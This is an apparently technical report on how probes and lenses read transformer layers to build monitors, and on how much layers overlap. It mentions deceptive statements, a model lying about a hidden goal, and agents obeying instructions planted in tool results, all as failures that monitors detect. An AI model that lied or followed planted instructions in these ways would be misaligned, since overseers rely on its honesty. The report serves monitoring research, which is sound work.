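# Redundancy and complementarity of layer-wise readouts in transformer language models

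## Readouts, monitors and the three ways layers can overlap

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and after each layer it holds an internal state, which is a long list of numbers for every token position. A layer-wise readout is a rule that turns the state after one layer into a score or a prediction. Developers use readouts to watch for model failures such as false answers, deceptive statements and sabotage by AI agents. Readouts of the same event from different layers may repeat one another (redundancy), or each may supply something the others lack (complementarity). Whether a monitor should read one layer or many depends on the balance between the two.

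### The residual stream

Each token position starts out with an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector on entry to layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the update. The formula leaves out one thing. A layer consists of an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately, so the update also depends on the states at earlier positions in the text.

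"Residual stream" is the name that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use for this running vector. Applying the rule from the bottom of the network upwards gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} F_k(h_k),$$

the embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do little else but cancel. Their experiments used toy models of at most two layers, but the additive structure belongs to the architecture and holds for large models too.

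The vectors before and after a layer differ by a single update, so we might expect neighbouring layers to hold similar information. But an update can also add content that no earlier state held in readable form, or remove content that was easy to read one layer before, so reading the state at several depths may reveal information that a single layer would miss.

### Probes and lenses

Reading a layer means copying $h_\ell$ during the forward pass (one run of the text through the network) and applying a rule to it. The copying does not change the model's behaviour.

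The commonest rule is a linear probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on the states of a frozen model. For one layer and one token position it computes

$$s_\ell = w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \sigma(s_\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_\ell}}.$$

The weight vector $w_\ell$ picks out a direction in the state, the score $s_\ell$ measures how far the state lies along it, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 2, for instance, becomes 0.88. To train the probe, the developer collects texts with known labels ($y=1$ for a failure, $y=0$ otherwise), runs them through the model, stores the states at layer $\ell$, and adjusts $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the average of

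$$-\bigl[y\log p_\ell + (1-y)\log(1-p_\ell)\bigr]$$

as small as possible. This is ordinary logistic regression with the residual stream as its input. A probe for another layer needs its own weights.

Probing began as a diagnostic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on what information a linear rule can decode at each point in a network, and describes how the same tools were later used as live safety monitors.

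A text has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for choosing or combining them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several rules on Llama-3.3-70B, including the mean over tokens, the maximum, a learned weighting and the last token alone. The last token consistently did badly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) read the last token with their simplest probes, but often after appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed answer. A comparison between layers should use the same token rule throughout, because otherwise a difference in token position can be mistaken for a difference in depth.

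A lens is a readout of another sort. It converts an intermediate state into a distribution over next tokens, as if the model had to answer at that point. The logit lens reuses the model's own final step:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\bigr),$$

where LN is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, which assigns a number to every token in the vocabulary; the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. This amounts to setting all the remaining updates to zero. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top guess was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers.

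The tuned lens passes the state $h_\ell$ through a learned affine map, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, then applies the logit lens. Each layer has its own map, trained to make the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final-layer distribution.

Training a probe requires labelled examples of every concept it is to detect, whereas a trained lens takes its target from the model's own output, as Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. But a lens gives word probabilities, which somebody still has to turn into a score for the failure in question. One candidate is the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" after a question about honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues compute this difference at the model's output as a baseline, and a lens would make it available at every layer. In *The Depth of a Prediction*,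 Riccio and Maturo (2026) use a lens to record how improbable the actual next word is at each layer, but they use these values to predict human reading times, not model failures. They remark that such layer-by-layer predictors are strongly correlated.

### From a score to an alarm

A score alone does not stop anything, so an operator deploys it with an aggregation rule and a threshold (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). This report calls the three together a "monitor".

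The word "error" is ambiguous here, because both the language model and the monitor can make errors. A model failure is an error by the language model, such as a false answer. A miss occurs when the model fails and the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm without a model failure. The model's reliability does not determine the monitor's quality.

The number of misses depends on how failure is defined. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They establish the belief externally, from clear evidence in the conversation, from what the model says once a pressure to lie is gone, or from what its training must have taught it. Under this definition, a probe that doesn't flag an honest mistake has not missed a failure, whereas a monitor for factual errors would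 have. In one of their tests, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but the denial is true for one model and a lie for the other. Their strongest probe, which reads many layers and tokens at once, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual summary of how well a score ranks failures above everything else. If $S^+$ is the score of a random failure and $S^-$ that of a random non-failure, then

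$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. No threshold appears in it. The false-positive rate and the recall both depend on one: the false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that set off the alarm, and recall is the share of failures that do. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate combines them. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, sets the threshold accordingly, and then counts how many failures the monitor catches.

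Suppose a probe gives four failures the scores 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40, and ten non-failures the scores 0.90, 0.50, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each of the top three failures outranks nine non-failures and the last one outranks seven, so the failure scores higher in 34 of the 40 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. An alarm for every score above 0.60 catches three of the four failures and flags one of the ten non-failures, which is 75% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5%, none of the ten non-failures may trigger an alarm. The threshold then has to rise to 0.90 to exclude the one high-scoring non-failure, and recall drops to zero.

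The detection rates of real monitors also fall steeply at low false-positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by tool-using agents, reports that a linear probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash detects falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe for high-stakes conversations caught 43% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, while their best language-model monitor caught 55%. Gao's probe, which predicted whether an agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in its tool results, reached an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC is computed over single attempts, while the 5% limit applies to batches of ten attempts at one task. The 38 positives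 also fell slightly short of the minimum the study had set in advance.

The operator estimates the threshold from a set of non-failures held out for this purpose. Gao calculates that certifying a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent non-failures. Even a certified threshold can exceed its target rate when the data change. In the experiment with the planted instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. A higher AUROC at one layer, or from several layers combined, therefore means a better monitor only if recall at a tolerable false-positive rate also rises.

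### Overlap in states, in scores and in misses

Two layers can resemble each other in their internal states, in the scores their readouts produce, or in the failures their monitors miss. People often infer one kind of resemblance from another, but this inference is unreliable.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish representational similarity, which compares the internal states of whole networks, from functional similarity, which compares their outputs. They note that networks can be similar in either sense without being similar in the other. The measures for internal states also apply to two layers of one model, and a probe's score can serve as each layer's output for the functional comparison.

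Two layers can have similar states but different probe outputs, or the reverse, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the state be $(10, 1)$ at one layer and $(10, -1)$ at another. Their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way, is 0.98, but a probe that reads only the second coordinate gives $+1$ at the first layer and $-1$ at the second. If the states are instead $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$, the cosine is $-0.98$ and the same probe gives identical scores. This happens because a probe depends on one direction among thousands, while a similarity measure for states weighs all of them, mostly by how large the states are along each. Klabunde and colleagues observe that if two networks differ in their outputs, their states must differ at some layer, provided that the final classifier cannot explain the difference. That condition fails when each layer has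 its own trained probe, since the probes' outputs may differ simply because training gave them different weights.

The correlation between two layers' scores also doesn't show whether their monitors miss the same failures. If two failures score 0.55 and 0.45 at one layer and 0.45 and 0.55 at another, and the threshold is 0.50 at both, each monitor misses the failure that the other catches. The two layers' scores could still be almost perfectly correlated over a large test set, if both are high for most failures and low for nearly everything else. Weakly correlated scores can also occur with shared misses, if some failures leave no trace that a linear rule can find at any layer.

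Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that two probes make errors on the same inputs. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) made this point about image classifiers and human observers. The table shows three invented probes on ten examples, five of which are failures.

| Example | Model failure? | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 2 | yes | **miss** | **miss** | alarm |
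| 3 | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 4 | yes | alarm | alarm | **miss** |
| 5 | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 6 | no | silent | silent | silent |
| 7 | no | **false alarm** | **false alarm** | silent |
| 8 | no | silent | silent | silent |
| 9 | no | silent | silent | **false alarm** |
| 10 | no | silent | silent | silent |

Each of the three is right on eight of the ten examples, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. A and B err on the same two examples, so adding B to A changes nothing. A and C share no errors, so an alarm that goes off when either one does catches all five failures, but raises two false alarms instead of one.

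Raw agreement is a poor guide to the difference, because two accurate probes agree on most examples however much their errors overlap. Two independent probes with 80% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of examples ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Geirhos and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement. Kappa is 0 when two probes agree as often as independent probes would, 1 for A and B, and $-0.25$ for A and C, the lowest possible value when both probes are 80% accurate. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa cannot be high for two classifiers whose accuracies differ substantially, so a low value between a good layer and a bad one may mostly reflect the gap in quality.

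### What reading more layers could buy

A single forward pass already computes the state at every layer, so McKenzie and colleagues treat the states as requiring no extra computation. They estimate that their method uses about a million times less computation than monitors that are themselves language models. They read one layer, number 31 of 80, chosen by cross-validation. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. With linear probes, each further layer adds one set of weights and one dot product, so computation is hardly an obstacle to reading more layers.

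False alarms are a more serious problem. Gao works out how they accumulate when one task offers several occasions for an alarm, and the same arithmetic applies to monitors on several layers. Suppose six monitors each have a false-positive rate of 5%, and any one of them can raise the alarm. Their combined rate would be 26% if their false alarms were independent ($1 - 0.95^6$), but would stay at 5% if they all erred on the same texts. Shared false alarms therefore keep the combined rate down, but monitors that all miss the same texts catch no more together than one does alone.

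Gao points out that a fixed model's internal states are a deterministic function of its input, so an observer with unlimited means of analysis would learn nothing from them beyond what the input provides. Similarly, the states at one layer, taken over all token positions, determine the states at every later layer. A later layer can therefore add information only for readouts of limited power. For example, a linear probe may extract something at layer 40 that it could not extract at layer 20, even though the layer 20 states already determined it.

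## Why neighbouring layers hold similar information

A layer adds its output to the state it receives, so the new state still contains the old one. This makes the states at neighbouring layers similar whatever the layers compute. Suppose that all updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another, so that no layer repeats or cancels anything that another has added. Leaving out the embedding, the state after $i$ layers is then a sum of $i$ perpendicular vectors, and its cosine similarity with the state at a later layer $j$ is

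$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{i}{\sqrt{i}\,\sqrt{j}}=\sqrt{\frac{i}{j}}.$$

The cosine similarity is 0.98 between layers 20 and 21, and 0.5 between layers 10 and 40. Neighbouring layers become more similar with depth because each new update is smaller relative to what has already accumulated.

Measurements on trained models are consistent with this explanation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares the length of each layer's update with the length of the resulting state. The average ratio was 0.54 in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and 0.18 in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64. If an update of that relative length were at right angles to the incoming state, the states before and after it would have a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Pythia and 0.98 in Qwen.

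### Centred kernel alignment

A cosine compares two states for a single text. To compare two layers over a whole collection of texts, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $H$ hold the states of $n$ texts at one layer, one row per text, and let $H'$ hold the states of the same texts at another layer. After subtracting its mean from every column, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,H')=\frac{\lVert H'^\top H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H\rVert_F\,\lVert H'^\top H'\rVert_F},$$

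where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pairs of texts that have similar states at one layer also have similar states at the other.

CKA is unaffected by several differences between layers. Subtracting the means removes any shift that is the same for all texts, and rescaling or rotating all the states doesn't change the result either. CKA equals 1 exactly when $H'=cHQ$ for some positive number $c$ and some orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection). As with the cosine, the direction that a probe uses may hardly affect the result. Two layers with a high CKA therefore arrange the texts in much the same way, but the same probe may not work at both.

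### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues condense the CKA values for all pairs of layers into one number. Let $H_i$ hold the states of all texts at layer $i$ of a model with $L$ layers. The effective depth is then

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)},$$

which is 1 divided by the average CKA over all $L^2$ ordered pairs of layers, each layer's pairing with itself included. Gahtan and colleagues write the same quantity as a sum over the distances between layers. If different layers have nothing in common, only the $L$ self-pairings contribute, the average is $1/L$, and the effective depth is $L$. If all layers have a CKA of 1 with one another, the effective depth is 1. Every other case falls between these bounds.

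The value for unrelated updates follows in a few lines. Suppose that the updates of different layers are uncorrelated and all have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The state at layer $i$ then has covariance $i\Sigma$. Its covariance with the state at a later layer $j$ is also $i\Sigma$, because the two states share exactly the first $i$ updates. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j)=\frac{\lVert i\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert i\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert j\Sigma\rVert_F}=\frac{i}{j}\qquad(i<j).$$

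For a fixed $j$, the values $i/j$ add up to $(j-1)/2$, so all pairs with $i<j$ together contribute $L(L-1)/4$. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the $L$ self-pairings gives $L(L+1)/2$, and

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2}=\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This is 1.71 for six layers and 1.94 for 32. Even if every layer contributed something entirely new, a model with any number of layers would have an effective depth below 2.

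Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging the states over all tokens in each passage. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Layers | Average CKA of adjacent layers | Effective depth | Value for orthogonal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.862 | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.964 | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.988 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
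| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 0.910 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.973 | 1.34 | 1.97 |

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the orthogonal-update value, by 21% to 44%. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also falls below it, by 34%, when every token's state is scaled to the same length before averaging. Averaging over tokens might also hide differences that a probe at a single token would detect. When the team used only the second token of each passage, all the models except the six-layer Pythia still fell below the orthogonal-update value, though several were closer to it.

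The measured effective depth is lower than predicted mainly because the updates of different layers are correlated. Accounting for the measured sizes of the updates and for the embedding does not close the gap in any model. The prediction falls below the measured effective depth in all sixteen models once it accounts for the measured correlations between updates. Layers therefore repeat one another to some degree, but the states are more varied than those average correlations would suggest.

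Most of the reduction in effective depth, from $L$ to just under 2, comes from residual addition and would occur even if no two layers did anything alike. An effective depth of 1.2 therefore doesn't show that a model does hardly more than one layer's worth of computation. Models with random weights also have low values. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.1, so training made its layers more distinct, but in Qwen3.5-4B training lowered the value from about 1.5 to 1.1.

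Gahtan and colleagues found evidence for the same cause in a small 12-layer model by multiplying the carried-over state by a constant before adding each update. With a constant of 0.75, the effective depth stayed at about 1.1. It rose to about 1.5 with a constant of 0.5 and about 3.2 with 0.25, but those two models learned nothing beyond the frequencies of single characters. The similarity of the states therefore seems to be part of what makes a deep network trainable, at least in this setting.

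### Removing layers

Another way to look for redundancy is to remove layers from a model and measure how much worse it performs. The similarity of states across the whole model is a poor guide to which layers to remove. Gahtan and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-3.1-8B by how much leaving each one out changes the effective depth. Skipping two layers chosen by that ranking raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 4.6 to 662. Skipping the layers that least change the direction of the state raised perplexity to only 5.8 with two layers removed and 56 with eight.

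*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of language models have mostly found the expendable layers between the middle and the end of the network. The final layer is usually not among them. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) cites work on Llama and GPT models in which removing deep layers did little harm as long as the last one stayed. It also cites an earlier study of other models that found the redundancy in shallower layers. Zhang and colleagues tested 3,018 pruned configurations of transformers that reconstruct 3D scenes from images, and found the largest group of removable layers near the start. The location of redundant layers evidently varies between transformers.

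Even within one language model, which layers are redundant depends on the objective used to judge them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from three models with about 8 billion parameters. They chose the layers using one of two calibration objectives: low perplexity on web text, or a high likelihood of correct answers relative to incorrect ones on commonsense questions. They removed an unbroken run of middle-to-late layers under the perplexity objective, but layers scattered through the network under the question-answering objective.

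The two choices had very different effects on the prediction of ordinary text but similar effects on question answering. After Qwen3 8B lost nine layers chosen for perplexity in a single pass, its average perplexity on three text collections was 32. With nine layers chosen for question answering removed instead, it was about 54,000. Both versions correctly answered between 53% and 55% of the questions in six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74% for the intact model.

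The layers chosen for removal also depended on the search method. Kim and colleagues tried seven methods, and under the perplexity objective, no layer of Qwen3 8B was removed by all seven. The results were more consistent for the two Llama models, with an average overlap of 0.63 between the sets of removed layers (1 would mean identical sets). The team changed the objective and the calibration texts together, which weakens the comparison of objectives, and ran each setting with only one random seed.

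Many of these layers are not fully redundant. Removing seven of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers without retraining lowered its scores on the reasoning benchmarks by 13 to 19 percentage points. Gahtan and colleagues note that pruning studies have reported 25% to 50% of layers as removable, but under their own stricter limit of a 10% rise in perplexity, none of eight models could lose four layers.

Removal tests bear only indirectly on readouts, because they delete a layer's update while a probe reads the accumulated state. If the update at layer 20 is small enough to delete, a probe after layer 20 can probably read little that was not already present after layer 19. But neither calibration objective measures whether the model is lying, so a layer that contributes nothing to predicting web text might still write the one component that a deception probe needs.

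### The jump at the final layer

The similarity between neighbours often breaks down at the end of the network. Shibata and colleagues measure how far a layer turns the state by its displacement,

$$\Psi_\ell=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)\bigr),$$

which is 0 when the direction is unchanged and 1 when it is reversed. They computed it for eight open-weight models on 100 texts. Most middle layers had displacements below 0.1, which means a cosine above 0.8, and then the displacement rose sharply in the last layer or the one before. Adding up the increases over the last two layers gives between 0.07 and 0.28, depending on the model. A rise of 0.20, from 0.03 to 0.23 for instance, takes the cosine between neighbouring states from 0.94 down to 0.54.

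The jump grows during training. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the jump at the last layer was 0.011 after a fifth of the training steps and 0.10 at the end. But the jump isn't necessary for good performance. When Shibata and colleagues trained Llama-type models of three sizes and penalized displacement, most heavily in the last layers, the jump shrank and performance on downstream tasks improved.

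Some information becomes harder to read near the output, although a large change in the state's direction does not by itself mean that information has disappeared. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026), probes that distinguish types of Greek sentence did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the final ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less regular pattern for token identity. Linear probes recovered it easily in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, and accuracy then rose somewhat before dropping again near the end. Information that a linear probe cannot find at one depth may therefore be readable both before and after it. The final layer is not a reliable substitute for the layers below it, even though it is closest to the model's answer.

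### Directions that rotate with depth

A probe fitted at one layer can fail at the next even when the two layers' states are almost identical. Suppose the state at some layer is $(20, c, 0)$, where $c$ is $+1$ if the model fails on the text and $-1$ otherwise. The next layer adds the update $(0, -c, c)$, which moves the signal from the second coordinate to the third and gives $(20, 0, c)$. The two states have a cosine similarity of 0.998, and the CKA between the layers is 1 because their centred states differ only by a rotation. But a probe that reads the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly at the first of these layers and scores every text zero at the next. A new probe fitted to the third coordinate separates them perfectly again, because the update changed the direction of the signal without losing any information.

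Directions can also turn without making a probe less accurate. If the update is $(0, 0, c)$ instead, the old signal stays in place and a copy of it appears in the third coordinate. The line between the average failure and the average non-failure turns by 45 degrees, but the old probe's scores don't change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes the general point, for pairs of related models, that a probe's scores change only when activations move along its weight vector. A large angle between two layers' directions is therefore only a reason to suspect that a probe will not transfer, and finding out whether it does requires a test on new data.

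The measured angles between a concept's directions at different layers are large. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) took 17 concepts in 29 models and computed, at every layer, the direction from the average state without the concept to the average state with it. It divided each model's depth into regions, each centred on a layer where texts with and without the concept are especially well separated. The average cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of a region was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given about 0.97. Between adjacent layers at the boundary of two regions, the average was 0.828.

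Henry works with absolute values, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no change. He is also a single independent researcher who withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper. But a separate measurement gives a similar result. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examines steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to a model's state to change its behaviour. In four models with 28 to 34 layers, the cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and by eight layers it had fallen almost to the level of random vectors. One direction, which came from prompts that gave the model a persona with a certain attitude to risk, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

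### Transfer of probes between layers

Fewer studies have tested transfer directly than have measured angles. In the most detailed test, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at 20 depths of Gemma-3-27B to predict which tasks the model would choose over others. The preference signal was present at almost every depth. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2, and it peaked at a little over 0.8 around layers 29 to 32.

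The direction of the signal was much less constant. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly at right angles to probes from layers 29 to 59, and probes from each group predicted poorly when Gilg and colleagues applied them to states from the other. Within the late group, neighbouring probes had cosines of 0.8 or more. So in this model, a developer could probably move a preference probe by a few layers in the second half of the network, but not from the first half to the second.

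A low cosine between two probes can exaggerate their differences. If two coordinates rise and fall together in the training data, a probe can put its weight on either and produce the same scores. Gilg and colleagues found a similar pattern in probes trained at one layer while the model played different characters. The average cosine between the probes was only 0.09, yet a probe from one character predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. Rotation measured from probe weights may be exaggerated for the same reason. Henry's directions, which are differences between averages, do not have this particular problem.

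Transfer may also work better in one direction than the other. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, found that probes worked better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it. This would make sense if layers mostly add information to the stream and seldom erase it, because later layers would then keep earlier signals and also contain new ones that earlier layers lack. The early preference probes in Gemma did not carry over to later layers in this way, so the result for tabular data may not hold for language models.

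Separately fitted probes at two layers can still give nearly the same scores. In the three-coordinate example, the two probes are at right angles yet agree on every text. Measuring how closely real probes agree requires comparing their scores directly.

Besides changing from layer to layer, a direction can change with the prompt, and by different amounts at different depths. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements with an instruction either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed the direction that separates true from false statements under each instruction. Once the true and false statements had separated, the honest and lying directions were roughly parallel. The two directions then rotated apart, reaching right angles in the middle layers and becoming nearly opposite by the later layers. The pattern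 held for many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie that the team wrote.

A truth probe trained at a late layer on honest answers only would tend to score true statements as false and false ones as true when the model is lying on instruction. A probe trained on the same data at an earlier layer would still rank the statements correctly. Both layers hold the information in linear form, and cross-validated probes were accurate in each condition, but only the earlier layer encodes it the same way when the model lies. When the model gave false answers because it did not know the truth, Yang and colleagues did not find this geometry. True and false statements were less clearly separated, and in the later layers the states formed curves with no single direction for a probe to follow.

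## Which layer reads best, and how stable that choice is

A signal's direction changes with depth, so developers usually train a separate probe at each layer and compare the results. A plot of probe accuracy against layer number is called a depth profile. The simplest way to use one is to keep only the probe at the peak. This works if the peak is real and stays in place when the data change, but published layer sweeps give reasons to doubt both.

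### The shape of depth profiles

Many profiles start low near the input, climb through the first half of the network and then stay almost flat. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an example from a 70-billion-parameter model, where probes predict which prompts will trigger an unusual kind of response. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. It stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so choosing any layer in that range would have lost at most about four percentage points.

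*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a similar curve for probes that estimate how many more tokens Qwen3-4B will write. Most of the improvement came in the middle third of the network, and the upper third added none. Earlier work found layers 8 to 15 the most informative for output length. The difference may come from the choice of model or readout, so neither range of layers can be assumed to work best for other models or readouts.

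Other profiles have a clearer peak. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They counted a problem as sensitive if changing the detail cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Their probes predicted sensitivity from the model's state before it began to answer. The AUROC rose after layer 14 and peaked at 0.760 at layer 18 of 28.

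The final layer is seldom the best. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the states of every layer as text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. The pattern held for both transformers and Mamba, a different architecture. They suggest that middle layers discard low-level noise but keep most of the useful information, while the last layer can become too specialised in predicting the next token.

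These gains compare the best of many layers with one fixed layer, which favors the intermediate layers even if all layers are equally good. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 16% gap, but it could explain part of a 2% gap. None of the 32 tasks involves detecting a model failure.

How accuracy changes with depth also depends on the property being probed. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on 25 models to identify a word's dictionary form (walk for walked) and its inflection (past tense). Linear classifiers identified the dictionary form best in the first few layers, and their accuracy then declined, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at almost every depth. Small neural networks lost less accuracy than linear classifiers on the dictionary form, so part of the decline reflects the limits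 of a linear readout.

Even two closely related targets can have different layer profiles in the same model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines written reasoning in a 42-layer model. A small neural network trained to detect error propagation did best in layers 22 to 28 and reached 86% at layer 28. Probes that detect when the model bypasses its reasoning reached about 80% across layers 10 to 25. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) compares 31 models on 30 embedding tasks and likewise finds differences between architectures and tasks that the final layer alone does not reveal.

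The best layer can also depend on model size. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models spelling questions, such as what the last letter of "cat" is, and probed the state from which each model would answer. Probe accuracy had a similar bump at about 10% of depth in every model, then rose again past the halfway point, much further in larger models than in small ones. The best layer in a small model could therefore be one of the first few, so a developer cannot assume that the best relative depth in a small model carries over to a large one.

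### How much the best layer moves

The best layer can change even when the model and the task stay the same. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. They used probes to identify the action word paired with that noun. Each run used 200 trials to fit the probes, 200 to choose a layer, and 200 to measure the result. The chosen layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.92 of the models' depth. When the team repeated the procedure with three random seeds, the chosen layer changed for 10 of the 16 models.

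With 200 validation trials, this much movement is not surprising. Suppose two layers have equally accurate probes, and exactly one probe is right on 10% of the trials. The difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1/200}$, or 2.2 percentage points. Any layer within two or three points of the true best therefore has a fair chance of scoring highest in a given sample. If accuracy varies little across layers, this may include half of the network.

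Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that the choice of layer was much more stable in some models than in others. They trained probes to recognise robot instructions with a harmful purpose, such as turning on a stove to burn a cat's paws. They tested each probe on one of five kitchen tasks, after choosing its layer using the other four. The search left out the first quarter of each network. The table shows the layers chosen for five of their six models.

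| Model | Type | Layers searched | Layers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | language | 8–32 | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 |
| Prismatic-7B | vision and language | 8–32 | 32, 32, 32, 14, 32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | robot control | 8–32 | 22, 15, 11, 24, 21 |
| PaliGemma-3B | vision and language | 4–18 | 14, 13, 13, 12, 14 |
| π0.5 | robot control | 4–18 | 6, 4, 6, 14, 4 |

The layer chosen for OpenVLA-OFT ranges from 11 to 24, even though any two of its training sets share three of their four tasks. Prismatic's one switch, from layer 32 to layer 14, may mean little, because its probes separated the classes almost perfectly and so a tiny difference could have decided the choice.

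In *BLADE*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis of repeated layer selection. Their probe estimates whether a reasoning model has written enough to answer correctly, so that the model can stop early. They first train a large probe on all layers. A selector then learns a weight for each layer and keeps the four with the highest weights. They ran the selector ten times on the same data split, with Qwen3-8B and with Qwen3-4B.

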